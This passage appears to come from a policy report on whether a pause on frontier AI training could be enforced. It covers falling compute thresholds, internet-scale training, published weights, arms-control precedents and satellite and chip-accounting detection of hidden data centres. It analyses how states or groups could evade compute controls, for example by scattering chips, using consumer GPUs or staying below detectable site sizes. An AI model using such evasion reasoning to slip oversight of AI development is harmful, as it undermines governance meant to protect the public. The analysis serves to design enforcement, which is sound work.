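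A regulator could respond by lowering the compute threshold. To keep the same model out of reach for two years, it would have to cut a limit of 10^25 FLOP to about 10^24 if efficiency improved at the slowest rate, and to 4 × 10^22 if it improved 16-fold a year. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* acknowledges that efficiency gains would soon outdate any fixed limit and suggests that an expert panel revise it whenever a model reaches a known level of performance with less computing. Revising the limit helps at sites the regulator can see. But as Barnett (2026) points out in *The Closing Window*, the same progress also brings the model within reach of clusters too small to monitor, and chip controls would probably become useless if a single consumer graphics card were enough to train it.

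Barnett, who also works at MIRI, concludes that a pause lasting more than a few months would need limits on research as well as on chips. He would restrict work on general capabilities and on training across scattered sites, and might have officials interview researchers regularly. It would help that fairly few people can currently advance frontier AI. But researchers can move to a country that does not cooperate, and the plan would be much weaker if AI systems could do the research.

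The table may understate how many chips a group working alone would need. Mertens and colleagues found that every major developer used computing more efficiently than the typical small one, by a factor of 2.3 for DeepSeek and about 60 for Microsoft. Even within one company, the most efficient tenth of models used computing 41 times as efficiently as the bottom tenth. At the slowest rate of progress, a group a tenth as efficient as the leading developers would need 3,200 chips after two years, more than the best developers need today. If efficiency improves 16-fold a year, the same handicap would delay the group by only ten months.

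Progress may also depend on large runs. The Epoch AI essay describes an experiment comparing the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM. The transformer was 6.3 times more efficient in a run of 10^15 FLOP and 26 times more efficient at 3 × 10^16. Extrapolating to 10^23 FLOP gives an advantage of more than 20,000 times, but that extends the data by five orders of magnitude. If many improvements work this way, some of the measured progress comes from building bigger models and would stop if models stopped growing. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) draws a similar conclusion but adds that a long shortage of computing might lead researchers to find methods that suit small runs, as university laboratories already do. A pause would create such a shortage for everyone.

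### Training over the internet

So far this section has assumed that the group needs all its chips in one place. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes two alternatives: large companies can link several of their own data centres, and volunteers can pool scattered machines over the internet. Pooling matters more here because volunteers already own their chips, so export officers won't see a sale.

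Slow internet connections are the main obstacle to training a model across many sites. In ordinary training, the chips exchange updates after every step. Epoch AI calculated in *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) that training a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 this way over a home connection would take about 5,000 years. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). DiLoCo, a method published in 2023, lets each site train alone for up to 500 steps before sharing its updates. Developers can also compress what the sites send.

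Prime Intellect, a company that organises such networks, used both techniques to train INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model, in 2024. The sites trained separately for about 38 minutes at a time, then spent 7 minutes synchronising. The run took 6 × 10^22 FLOP, an amount that 17 H100s in one room could have performed in 100 days. By the end of 2025, the largest finished runs of this kind had used between 6 × 10^22 and 6 × 10^23 FLOP, about a thousandth of the computing used to train the largest models of the day, such as Grok 4.

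In a bigger attempt that December, Covenant AI's Templar network was training a model with 72 billion parameters at an effective speed of 9 × 10^17 FLOP a second, about a three-hundredth of what a frontier data centre could reach. In theory, 100 days at that speed would yield 8 × 10^24 FLOP, close to the EU's threshold, but no network had then finished a run even a tenth that size. If the model were trained on as much text as INTELLECT-1, it would need only about 4 × 10^23 FLOP.

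The compute used in training runs over the internet has grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, against 5-fold for frontier runs. If both trends held, internet runs would catch up in about five and a half years, but Epoch AI doubts that volunteers can gather enough chips this decade. The largest volunteer network ever, Folding@home, which simulates proteins, reached a speed that would allow about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days. A network as costly as Bitcoin's, worth around $30 billion, could do 3 × 10^27 FLOP. Nobody has shown that AI training could attract a network of either size.

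Such a network would suit a secret group badly because it has to recruit strangers. The group could instead make itself harder to find by scattering its own chips among several sites. Spreading a run over eight sites instead of one reduces performance about as much as cutting the computing by a factor of 1.5. By extrapolation, ten sites would raise the requirement from 2,900 chips to about 4,500. Because scattering increases the number of chips the group has to buy, a supply control would still constrain it somewhat.

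That hold weakens if the group can use hardware that nobody controls. Pluralis Research, another company in this field, has split models between machines so that each holds only a part, which makes it possible to use consumer graphics cards. Most proposals for a pause concentrate on data-centre chips. Koopmanschap and Barten, for instance, leave consumer cards out of their analysis and say more research is needed on whether someone could use them to break a rule.

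### Published weights

A group that can download a model doesn't need to train one. Some developers publish their models' weights, and the weights of the best such models take up about one terabyte, according to Barnett. Downloading that much data over a 60-megabit-per-second home connection takes about 37 hours. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a few. Supply controls strict enough to prevent a group from getting those few chips would also have to prevent ordinary businesses from buying a server.

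Nobody can recall weights once they are public. Barnett considers proving that every copy is gone an unsolved problem even for a model its developer never released, since normal training leaves many copies on different machines. He therefore argues that a government has to act before anyone trains a dangerous model.

Published models trail the best private ones. In late September 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 led the Intelligence Index with a score of 58, according to Artificial Analysis's page *Claude Opus 5.5 (max with fallback)*. Xiaomi gave a score of 46.3 for its MiMo-V2.6-Pro, the highest-scoring open model in the comparison Xiaomi cited, as SiliconANGLE reported in *Xiaomi introduces Mimo-V2.6 series open-source AI model family*. Converting this gap of about 12 points into months would require scores for older private models on the same version of the index.

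The group could also improve the model it downloads. If further training took 1% of the original computing, a model trained with 10^25 FLOP would need another 10^23, or 29 H100s for 100 days, costing $700,000 to $1.5 million. The 1% figure is plausible for modest changes. Scher believes post-training took less than 10% of the pre-training total for the great majority of the models he studied, though Grok 4 used much more. The Epoch AI essay lists an estimate by Davidson and others (2023) that a single post-training technique usually improves a model as much as 5 to 30 times more training compute would. At the low end, 29 chips would improve the model as much as 14,500 chips used for ordinary training over the same 100 days. Publishers have usually applied the best-known techniques already, so a group would gain that much only from techniques the publisher had missed or deliberately left out.

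For INTELLECT-2, Prime Intellect coordinated more than 800 volunteer machines over the internet to further train an existing model with 32 billion parameters. The machines mostly generated practice answers, which requires far less communication between machines than pre-training, so this kind of work is easy to spread across small sites.

### Falling behind while catching up

Defenders of chip controls can reply that better methods help the leaders too. If a group has 290 H100s and the leader runs 10^26 FLOP, the leader has 100 times the group's computing. Frontier runs have grown about 5-fold a year, so in two years the leader would have 2,500 times as much. Methods available to both would not change that ratio. Over the same two years, at the slowest rate of progress in methods, the group's 290 chips would be able to do what takes 2,600 now, so the group would reach older capabilities while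 falling further behind the newest ones.

There is good evidence that a rogue group with a few hundred chips is very unlikely to build the most capable model in the world. Mertens and colleagues attribute 80% to 90% of the best models' performance to the amount of computing. In their data, the computing used in frontier training runs grew about 5,000-fold, while methods shared across the field gave a 7.5-fold gain.

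Whether this lag is reassuring depends on the danger. If the danger is that someone will dominate everyone else with a superior system, a group that lags by several years is a minor threat. Leaders with better models may also be able to find and repair software flaws before the group can exploit them. But if a model becomes dangerous at a fixed level of skill, such as the ability to guide a novice through making a biological weapon, it stays dangerous even when others have better models. The Epoch AI essay raises the possibility that novices could afford to train such a model themselves soon after the leaders had built one.

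The reply is also weakest under a pause, because the leaders' runs stop growing. Suppose a pause begins when the best model has taken 10^26 FLOP to train, or 29,000 H100s running for 100 days. If the compute needed to match that model falls by a factor of 3 each year, a group would need 2,900 chips after about two years and 290 after a little over four. If it falls by a factor of 16 each year, the group would need 2,900 after ten months and 290 after twenty. Progress would probably slow without large runs and new models to copy from, but nobody has measured by how much.

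## Nuclear, chemical and biological weapons control as case studies

No government has tried to enforce a limit on AI training by treaty, so nobody has directly tested the claim that only verified treaties bind states. The closest evidence comes from half a century of efforts to keep governments and private groups from acquiring nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Some governments built such weapons while bound by a treaty, and others gave up their programmes for reasons that had little to do with a treaty.

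### How nuclear inspectors check a state

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). These states report the nuclear material at their civilian sites, and inspectors then weigh, count and sample it. Inspectors look for the loss of a "significant quantity", the IAEA's estimate of what one bomb needs, which is 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Critics think a bomb could be made with much less. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023), written mainly while Baker was a contractor for OpenAI's policy research team, is the fullest comparison with AI.

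Inspectors don't have to test everything. Suppose a store holds 1,000 containers and the state removes half a kilogram of uranium-235 from each of 50 of them, which adds up to 25 kilograms. An inspector who precisely measures n containers chosen at random will catch the theft with a probability of about

1 − 0.95^n.

With 45 measurements, the probability of detection is 90%, which is the lower end of the IAEA's standard for the most sensitive material. If the state takes all 25 kilograms from one container, a quick weighing of the whole store would find the loss.

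According to Baker, no state is known to have tried to divert a significant quantity from a site under these safeguards. But the calculation applies only to containers that the state has declared.

### Iraq's undeclared buildings

Iraq joined the NPT and accepted inspections, then ran a secret weapons programme for about a decade. Baute writes in *Timeline Iraq* (2004) that most of the work took place in undeclared buildings at the Tuwaitha research centre. Tuwaitha was also the only site where Iraq had declared nuclear material. The IAEA found thirty sites with nuclear activities after the 1991 Gulf War, according to the Washington Institute, a foreign-policy think tank.

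The inspectors had missed these sites partly because their agreement with Iraq was not designed to find them. Baker reports that the agreement's negotiators had expected national intelligence agencies to detect secret plants, and thought most states lacked the technical ability to build a complete set of them.

The UN Security Council's Resolution 687 made inspections a condition of the 1991 ceasefire and gave inspectors access to any person, document or place. Iraq still hid what it could and secretly destroyed equipment and records that summer. Inspectors found much of the programme by making unannounced visits, analysing particles wiped from surfaces, and studying what Iraq had bought abroad. The Council had allowed 45 days to remove Iraq's weapon-usable material, but the work took until early 1994.

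In August 1995 Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the former head of Iraq's weapons programmes, left the country. Iraq then handed over documents on centrifuges and weapon design before he could reveal them. Inspectors had missed some details despite four years of nearly unlimited access, though Baute maintains that they already knew the broad extent of the nuclear programme.

Inspections stopped in December 1998 and resumed in November 2002. In March 2003 the IAEA reported no sign that Iraq had revived its programme, and the American-led search after the invasion found nothing to contradict this. Baute, who directed the IAEA's Iraq office, had an interest in concluding that inspections work. His director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, credited both inspections and sanctions. Iraq had also just lost a war, and no state would accept an ordinary treaty that gave inspectors the powers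 they had there. Weapon inspections in Iraq, South Africa and Libya all took place under special mandates, and SIPRI (2023), the Stockholm peace research institute, stresses that none was legally a normal inspection.

The IAEA's member states strengthened ordinary inspections afterwards. The optional Additional Protocol of 1997 requires governments that adopt it to report more of their nuclear-related activity and, with some exceptions, to let inspectors visit suspect locations at short notice. By 2023, over half of the NPT's members without nuclear weapons had adopted it. Even under the Protocol, the IAEA learns of suspect sites mainly from national intelligence agencies.

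### North Korea and the limits of detection

North Korea is a better test of what happens after inspectors succeed. It joined the NPT in 1985, and inspections began in May 1992. According to a 1993 IAEA document, the plutonium North Korea had declared didn't match the waste left over from extracting it, and neither matched its claim that it had extracted plutonium only once. The inspectors concluded it probably had undeclared plutonium.

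The IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards* (2002) records that North Korea refused access to two sites that seemed to hold nuclear waste. In February 1993 the agency demanded a "special inspection", a power it had never used before, and North Korea refused that too. The IAEA's board found North Korea in breach on 1 April and referred the case to the Security Council, which called on North Korea to comply. In 1994 North Korea unloaded its reactor's fuel in a way that destroyed evidence of past diversion.

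A deal with the United States in October 1994 froze North Korea's reactors and plutonium plant. In return, North Korea was to receive new power reactors and, until they were ready, fuel oil. Inspectors stayed to monitor the freeze, which lasted eight years. In October 2002 the United States announced that North Korean officials had admitted to a separate uranium programme. The oil shipments stopped, and on 27 December North Korea ordered the inspectors out. It announced its withdrawal from the NPT in January 2003 and tested a bomb in October 2006.

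The inspectors caught North Korea within months, so detection was almost certain. But the NPT sets no penalties, and no other government was willing to seize the plutonium. North Korea kept it, like a firm that pays a fine but keeps its model, and because the country was isolated, it had little trade to lose. The freeze did delay the programme, but other governments had to pay for the freeze.

The treaty between Washington and Moscow that banned intermediate-range missiles ended in a similar way. Twenty-six years after it took effect, the United States accused Russia of secretly developing a forbidden missile. The United States later withdrew, but its withdrawal did not remove the missile. Both treaties allowed others to see a violation but left them to decide how to respond.

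### A treaty without verification

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in April 1972, bans the development and stockpiling of biological weapons. The United States had already ended its own offensive programme. The British draft provided for on-site verification, but the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated a final text that did not. American officials doubted that the Soviets would accept inspectors, according to Cross (2021), and the US negotiator described the convention as a "gentleman's agreement".

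In late 1971, a few months before signing the Biological Weapons Convention, the Soviet leadership approved a large expansion of its biological weapons programme. In testimony to the US Congress, *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, Leitenberg (2014) counts 40 to 50 research, development and production facilities. By 1990 the programme had tested 13 agents and the means of delivering them. American agencies had sent false messages through a double agent claiming that the United States was secretly continuing its own programme, but Leitenberg concluded from interviews with former officials that these messages had not affected the Soviet decision.

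Western governments obtained solid proof of the Soviet biological weapons programme only when the director of a Soviet laboratory defected in October 1989. American and British leaders and officials then pressed Moscow about it up to fifteen times between May 1990 and July 1991, without success. President Yeltsin admitted to the programme in 1992 and promised to end it. Russia agreed that year to open its military laboratories, but the talks on access collapsed in 1996, and three of the laboratories were still closed to outsiders in 2014. Outsiders did gain access to the civilian facilities, through American and European funding to convert them to peaceful work.

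The Soviet case supports requiring verification in treaties. But verification would have had to be quite intrusive, because much of a biological weapons programme can resemble vaccine research, and the Soviet Union might have refused to sign a treaty that required it. Diplomatic pressure also achieved little against the Soviet Union, a nuclear-armed state, even when it was close to collapse.

### Allies under pressure

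Diplomatic pressure worked much better against South Korea and Taiwan, which depended on the United States for their defence. South Korea's president, Park Chung Hee, authorised work on nuclear weapons technology in late 1974, according to the Nautilus Institute's *Park Chung Hee, the CIA, and the Bomb*. He also negotiated with France for a reprocessing plant, which would extract plutonium from spent reactor fuel. A CIA officer noticed the programme in early 1975. The United States, Canada and France cooperated to stop the purchase, according to the National Security Archive (2017). Park ended the French talks in January 1976 and suspended the programme that December. The IAEA had not noticed South Korea's foreign purchases.

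Taiwan took longer to stop. The CIA estimated in 1972 that Taiwan's Canadian research reactor could produce enough plutonium for two bombs a year. In 1973 its foreign minister assured American visitors that Taiwan had dropped the idea of a reprocessing plant. *U.S. Opposed Taiwanese Bomb during 1970s* (Burr, 2007) uses declassified cables to trace how Washington confronted Taipei over secret work in 1976, 1977 and 1978, and got a new promise each time. American teams inspected the nuclear institute, and the CIA recruited agents inside it. In January 1988 the institute's deputy director, Colonel Chang Hsien-yi, disappeared with his family, and American officials soon found a hot cell, a shielded room for handling highly radioactive material. Taiwan had separated no plutonium, but Washington made it dismantle the cell and shut down the reactor.

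The theory explains both the success and the repeated lapses. Suppose a bomb was worth 100 to Taiwan's leaders and American protection was worth 1,000. Any chance of being caught above about 9% (100 ÷ 1,100) would have deterred them, if they believed that Washington would withdraw its protection. They may have doubted that. The premier, Chiang Ching-kuo, complained that the Americans treated Taiwan "in a fashion which few other countries would tolerate".

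The United States also had unusually good information. According to a National Security Archive account, West German diplomats and members of Taiwan's own elite passed on what they knew, and Washington could discourage a dependent ally far more easily than a strong adversary. It had no comparable influence over India or Pakistan. The successes disprove the claim that only treaties can bind states, but mostly for states that already depend on the government enforcing the rule. Many countries depend on the United States for both defence and chips, but China, the most likely rival in frontier AI, does not depend on it for defence.

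### Interception, sabotage and strikes

Libya built secret nuclear facilities while under IAEA inspection, undetected by the inspectors. In October 2003 Western governments diverted the *BBC China*, a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya, to an Italian port and seized the parts. In December Libya announced that it would give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes. The seizure proved that Western intelligence had penetrated Libya's supply chain. But Libya had been under sanctions for years, and its officials had opened secret talks with Britain and the United States in March, so the seizure may only have sped up a decision already under way.

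Military attacks on nuclear sites have had mixed results. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in June 1981, before it began operating. Iraq built up the secret programme that the inspectors missed in the following decade, and some historians argue that the raid made its leaders more committed to getting a nuclear weapon. In 2007 Israel destroyed a building in Syria that the IAEA, years later, judged "very likely" to have been an undeclared reactor. Syria is not known to have replaced it. The results may have differed because of how much each government was willing to spend on a second attempt, since an air strike leaves a country with its money and most of its scientists.

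Iran has faced almost every kind of enforcement. The Stuxnet worm damaged some of its centrifuges around 2010, but Iran soon had more centrifuges than before. A 2015 agreement limited its enrichment and created a monitored channel for nuclear-related imports. Baker judges that Iran and North Korea both kept to their agreements for years, which probably slowed their programmes. The United States left the Iranian agreement in 2018, and Iran then openly expanded its nuclear work. Inspectors, using the Additional Protocol and tips from other governments, also found man-made uranium particles at three undeclared sites. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's main enrichment sites. Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA, which could no longer verify where Iran's highly enriched uranium was.

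These precedents matter for the proposal to deter AI projects by sabotage. An attack can set a programme back, but it may also drive it into secrecy and end the inspections that monitored it.

### Suppliers and groups

The parts on the *BBC China* came from a network run by A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist who had obtained centrifuge designs while working for a Dutch contractor in the 1970s. From the late 1980s the network sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. It used businesspeople and workshops in several countries, including a Malaysian factory that made the parts on the ship. Most of these people were private individuals who risked serious legal penalties, yet the trade lasted more than a decade before governments broke it up. Khan confessed on television in February 2004, and Pakistan's president pardoned him.

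Governments had already tried to control such sales. The Nuclear Suppliers Group formed after India exploded a nuclear device in 1974, using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied. Its members agree on common rules for nuclear exports, which each applies through its own laws. After Iraq bought ordinary industrial equipment for its secret programme, the group added rules in 1992 for goods with both civilian and nuclear uses. French and Canadian cooperation in the South Korean case is good evidence that suppliers can stop a state that cannot make the equipment itself. But Khan's customers found suppliers in countries with weak export laws. Modern chip smugglers also rely on third countries, including Malaysia, which was part of Khan's network too.

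The best-known case of a private group making a nuclear, chemical or biological weapon is Aum Shinrikyo, a wealthy Japanese religious movement with thousands of members. It bought chemicals through front companies, built its own plant and made sarin, a nerve agent. In June 1994 its members released sarin in the city of Matsumoto, killing eight people. In March 1995 they attacked the Tokyo subway, killing more than a dozen people and injuring thousands. Before the second attack, the police had found traces linked to sarin near the group's compound but had not yet raided it.

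The Chemical Weapons Convention, which has its own inspectors, did not take effect until 1997, after Aum's attacks. Aum's case is therefore little evidence of how well chemical supply controls work on a group, because it could buy most of what it wanted from ordinary firms in a rich country. It does show that a group can have a large budget, buildings and a recognised legal status without any government noticing the danger in time. Aum also tried to make biological weapons and failed despite its money, apparently because it lacked skill and suitable strains of bacteria. Customs controls had not kept those strains from it.

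In April 2004, less than three months after Khan's confession, the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1540. It requires every UN member not to help private groups obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to pass and enforce laws against such attempts, and to control the relevant materials, exports and finance. The resolution thus reaches a group by obliging its host government to act, as in the table of hypotheses, where a treaty binds rogue groups "only through governments that police it".

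A committee reviews states' reports on how they carry out UN Security Council Resolution 1540, but it has no inspectors and sets no automatic penalties. Malaysia passed a comprehensive law on strategic exports in 2010, six years after the resolution. Nobody can say how many groups the resolution has stopped, since few have tried to build nuclear, chemical or biological weapons and a group that gave up early would leave little trace.

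### Which instrument moved which actor

| Case | Actor | Instrument | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, to 1991 | State | Inspection of declared sites | Inspectors missed the programme for a decade |
| Iraq, 1991–2003 | Defeated state | Access anywhere, sanctions | Iraq lost its programme and did not revive it |
| North Korea, 1992–2006 | Isolated state | Inspection, then a paid freeze | Early detection and eight years' delay, then a bomb |
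| Soviet Union, 1972–1992 | Superpower | Treaty without verification | The programme expanded |
| South Korea, 1974–1976 | Dependent ally | American pressure, suppliers' refusal | Park suspended the programme |
| Taiwan, 1973–1988 | Dependent ally | American pressure, inspections and spies | Taiwan stopped after repeated lapses |
| Libya, 2003 | Sanctioned state | Sanctions, talks, seized shipment | Libya gave up its programme |
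| Iraq, 1981 | State | Air strike | Iraq turned to a secret programme |
| Syria, 2007 | State | Air strike | No known replacement |
| Iran, 2010–2025 | State | Sabotage, agreement, air strikes | Delays, then loss of inspectors' access |
| Khan network, to 2004 | Private suppliers | Export controls, intelligence | Sales to three states before governments broke it up |
| Aum Shinrikyo, 1994–1995 | Private group | Ordinary policing | Two sarin attacks before the police intervened |
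| Groups after 2004 | Private groups | Resolution 1540, through states | Unknown |

Baker cites a count of seven states that pursued nuclear weapons while non-nuclear members of the NPT: Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, South Korea, Syria and Yugoslavia. Only North Korea acquired a bomb, after announcing its withdrawal from the treaty. None of the seven gave up because a routine inspection had caught it. In most cases, something outside the treaty (a war, an ally's threat, sanctions or an air strike) did much to end the program. Inspections supplied the evidence or confirmed the result.

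### The cases missing from the record

These cases are a biased sample, because historians can study only the programmes that somebody discovered. Baker finds that the strongest inspection system of each kind has no known major failure. But only a few attempts to cheat those systems are known, and a violation that went unnoticed would not be on the list. Even a complete list would prove little, because a system that catches only 37% of violations still has about a 5% chance of catching three out of three.

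Baker gives two reasons to think that few nuclear secrets remain. A bomb deters enemies and brings prestige only if others know about it, and new governments often reveal what their predecessors did. South Africa, for example, dismantled and disclosed its arsenal. The first reason is weaker for AI, since a government could secretly use a forbidden model for research or hacking.

The table is also biased in the opposite direction, because it would omit any government that considered a bomb, looked at the inspections and never started a programme. Treaties may have deterred many such governments. The South Korean and Taiwanese cases rest mostly on American documents, which may exaggerate how much American pressure mattered.

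### Where the comparison with AI fails

The first difficulty is that AI chips have many civilian uses. Bomb-grade uranium has few, and a state rarely has an innocent reason to hide a nuclear plant, so discovering a hidden one is strong evidence of a violation. The same H100 chip can train a forbidden model or answer customers' questions for a bank, and companies have ordinary commercial reasons for keeping data centres private. There are also far more data centres than nuclear sites. The IAEA spent about $150 million on verification in 2022, and Baker's rough estimate is that inspections for AI would cost about the same or less, provided the rules covered only very large training runs in data centres. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) warns that a cheating state could link several sites of perhaps 5,000 chips each. Inspectors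 might then have to watch fairly small data centres, which would cost more.

Nuclear inspectors also have better instruments than AI inspectors would. Uranium enrichment scatters particles that a cotton swab can pick up long afterwards, and Baker finds no obvious equivalent for AI. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that arms control relies on physical measurements that experts can check against objective standards, whereas no accepted method can show in advance that an AI system will cause harm. This objection is strongest against a treaty that bans dangerous abilities. A limit on chips is easier to check because inspectors can count the chips, but the count does not show what they computed.

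AI models can also be copied. After inspectors removed Iraq's plutonium and enriched uranium, Iraq would have needed years of industrial work to get more. Deleting a forbidden model causes no such delay if another copy survives. A. Q. Khan's stolen centrifuge designs are the closest nuclear parallel, but his customers still had to build the machines and find uranium to enrich.

A handful of companies control the essential steps in making advanced chips, while uranium mines and nuclear facilities are spread over many countries. A chip suppliers' group could therefore be much smaller than the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and a state that it refused would have fewer other suppliers. Ansari expects this advantage to shrink as other countries build up their own chip industries.

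AI also changes faster than nuclear weapons technology. The amount of uranium needed for a bomb depends on physics, so the IAEA has used the same significant quantities for decades. Baker recommends starting with a limited AI inspection system and strengthening it later, because every strong nuclear inspection system grew out of a weaker one. But governments took six years after the discovery of Iraq's nuclear programme to agree on the Additional Protocol. At the slowest measured rate of progress, 3-fold a year, the computing needed to train a given model would fall 729-fold in that time, and a run that needs 2,900 chips today would need four. Ansari cites an estimate that chips able to report their own use would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to become common enough for a treaty to rely on.

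## Studies of whether a treaty could detect a cheating state

A government could cheat on an AI treaty at a data centre it had declared, or it could do as Iraq did and work in buildings the inspectors did not know about. Koopmanschap and Barten examined both possibilities by comparing eight proposals for AI treaties or for verifying them. For each type of measure, they looked for a breaking point, the project size below which the measure stops working.

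### Why hidden chips are the hardest part

Koopmanschap and Barten expect two of a treaty's three tasks, controlling declared chips and monitoring new ones, to stay feasible even if the treaty forbids fairly small training runs.

Inspectors at declared sites monitor each chip individually, so a lower limit on training does not make any one chip harder to watch. If every other check leaves doubt, the operator can cut the power to a whole building from a single point. A lower limit does raise the cost, because more actors can break the rule. This reasoning covers only specialised AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten leave open whether inspectors could use external devices to monitor older chips, which lack built-in security.

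The treaty body would track each new chip from the factory through testing and packaging to a monitored building. It would normally refuse transfers elsewhere and would halt production at any factory it could not track. Stealing chips in transit becomes more useful when a violation needs fewer of them, but Koopmanschap and Barten find no particular size at which tracking fails. They consider a secret factory for frontier chips infeasible today because it would be too large and complex. If a lower limit ever made a simpler factory useful, that factory would still be easier to find than the data centres it supplied.

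To find hidden chips, inspectors have to look for a building that nobody has reported. A smaller building leaves fewer traces and is harder to tell apart from ordinary buildings. If inspectors can track new chips, the search has to succeed only once, when the treaty begins, because no new chips can reach a hidden site afterwards. But a state that expected the treaty could set chips aside before signing it.

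### What a data centre looks like from outside

Chips turn almost all their electricity into heat, so the best outward sign of a data centre is its cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents gives off about 10 megawatts of heat, and removing it takes rows of cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which are economical only above 5 to 10 megawatts. The building might cover only 2,000 square metres, and a row of towers beside a building that small is conspicuous. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones.

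Facilities with 1,000 H100-equivalents usually have air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. A facility with 100 fits in a 12-metre container and has air-conditioning units like those on 43% of American commercial buildings.

Koopmanschap and Barten support this account with a program by Joshua Clymer (2025) that looks for data centres in satellite images. It found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts. The sample had no sites between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the size below which the program fails could lie anywhere in that range. Four misses are also weak evidence that it cannot find small sites. A program that found 30% of them would still miss four in a row about a quarter of the time (0.7^4 = 24%).

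A search also has to avoid flagging too many ordinary buildings. If it covered a million buildings and wrongly flagged 1% of them, inspectors would have 10,000 extra sites to check.

Electricity records offer a second signal, since data centres draw a steady load day and night. One estimate puts the number of data centres above 10 megawatts at 335 to 1,325 worldwide, which is probably too low because it lacks figures for many Chinese and company-owned sites. Smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also run continuously, and American officials have identified 137 of the mines, with a combined capacity of more than 10,000 megawatts. A search for sites with 1,000 H100-equivalents would have to consider between 1,325 and 30,000 data centres, and lowering the threshold to 100 would bring in millions of American businesses.

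Koopmanschap and Barten treat the two signals as independent, so combining them should narrow the list. If each test wrongly flagged 1% of 100,000 ordinary buildings, each would produce 1,000 false alarms, but with unrelated errors only about 10 buildings would trigger both. The real overlap would be larger, because a building that uses a lot of power also has to get rid of a lot of heat.

The methods also need different degrees of consent. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) sorts them into those that need little or no access to the suspected country, those that need its approval, and those that rely on rules for advanced hardware. Satellites need no permission, but aircraft need access to airspace, and power records need the cooperation of a utility that the suspected government may own. Instruments that detect vibration, noise or electromagnetic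 emissions have to be near the building, so they can confirm a suspicion but are of little use for finding sites.

### The breaking points

The table gives Koopmanschap and Barten's findings at four sizes. The training totals assume 100 days at 40% of peak speed, as before.

| Site (H100-equivalents) | Training in 100 days | If the state does not hide it | If the state hides it |
|---|---|---|---|
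| 100,000 | 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP | Detectable | Difficult to hide, but inspectors could not fully rule it out |
| 10,000 | 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP | Mostly detectable, chiefly by satellite | Inspectors could not rule it out |
| 1,000 | 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP | Hard to tell from a hospital or hotel | Harder still |
| 100 | 3.5 × 10^23 FLOP | No distinctive outward sign | Hiding it takes little effort |

In a short online summary, *Is a pause enforceable?* (2026), Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that a pause seems enforceable as long as a forbidden training run needs more than about 10,000 H100-equivalents, though concealment may raise that threshold. Any higher figure is the relevant one for a state breaking a treaty in secret, since it would have strong reason to hide the site. The 10,000 figure fits a company that has failed to declare a data centre.

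A hidden site of 10,000 chips could repeat the training of Llama 3.1 405B in about 110 days. As methods improve, training a given model takes fewer chips. At the slowest measured rate of progress, 3-fold a year, a model that takes 29,000 chips today would need fewer than 10,000 after about a year. At 16-fold a year, that would happen in less than five months.

Inspectors also have limited time. Suppose they have a 20% chance of finding a hidden site in any year. The chance of finding it during a 100-day training run is then only about 6%. If the state also spends a year building and equipping the site, the chance rises to about 25%, still far below the 91% needed to deter the hypothetical state in the theory section. Early signs, such as construction work, equipment orders and recruitment, could therefore matter more than anything the site gives off during training.

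### Looking for owners instead of buildings

Investigators can also look for hidden clusters by tracing chips to their owners. Koopmanschap and Barten use data from Epoch AI, which counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide and traced 15.7 million of them to the company that owned them. It attributed another 1.12 million to China as a whole and 3.36 million to other owners, including smaller known companies and unknown ones. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of this remainder too, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for, which they treat as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

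The limit is loose. A million H100s could do about 340 training runs of 10^25 FLOP at the same time, or three runs of 10^27. Epoch AI's separate median estimate of smuggling into China is 660,000 H100-equivalents, the same order of magnitude as a million.

Knowing who owns the chips does not reveal where they are. Epoch AI has identified the buildings that hold about 15% of the chips, or some 3 million, though it looked only for the largest data centres. Sales records can also point to an owner who no longer has the chips. Nvidia knew how many processors Megaspeed had imported but could not find about 50,000 of them at Megaspeed's sites.

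A government with inspectors, customs officers and subpoenas could track chips far better than a research institute working from public documents. It would need to, because the 2,900 chips for a run of 10^25 FLOP are about one in 7,000 of Epoch AI's total. A register would have to be accurate to about 0.014% to rule out a hidden stock of that size. Chip accounting and satellite searches complement each other, because accounting limits how many chips a state can hide in total and satellites make it risky to put them all in one place.

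Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the 10,000 figure rests on Clymer's analysis alone. Smaller sites may be detectable with more effort, and intelligence agencies may have abilities that open research does not show. Koopmanschap and Barten consider the effect of concealment very uncertain. They also leave out legal and commercial obstacles, how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement, and how other governments would respond after detecting a violation. The last omission is serious because North Korea got its bomb after inspectors had caught it cheating.

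### Inside the declared sites: the MIRI draft

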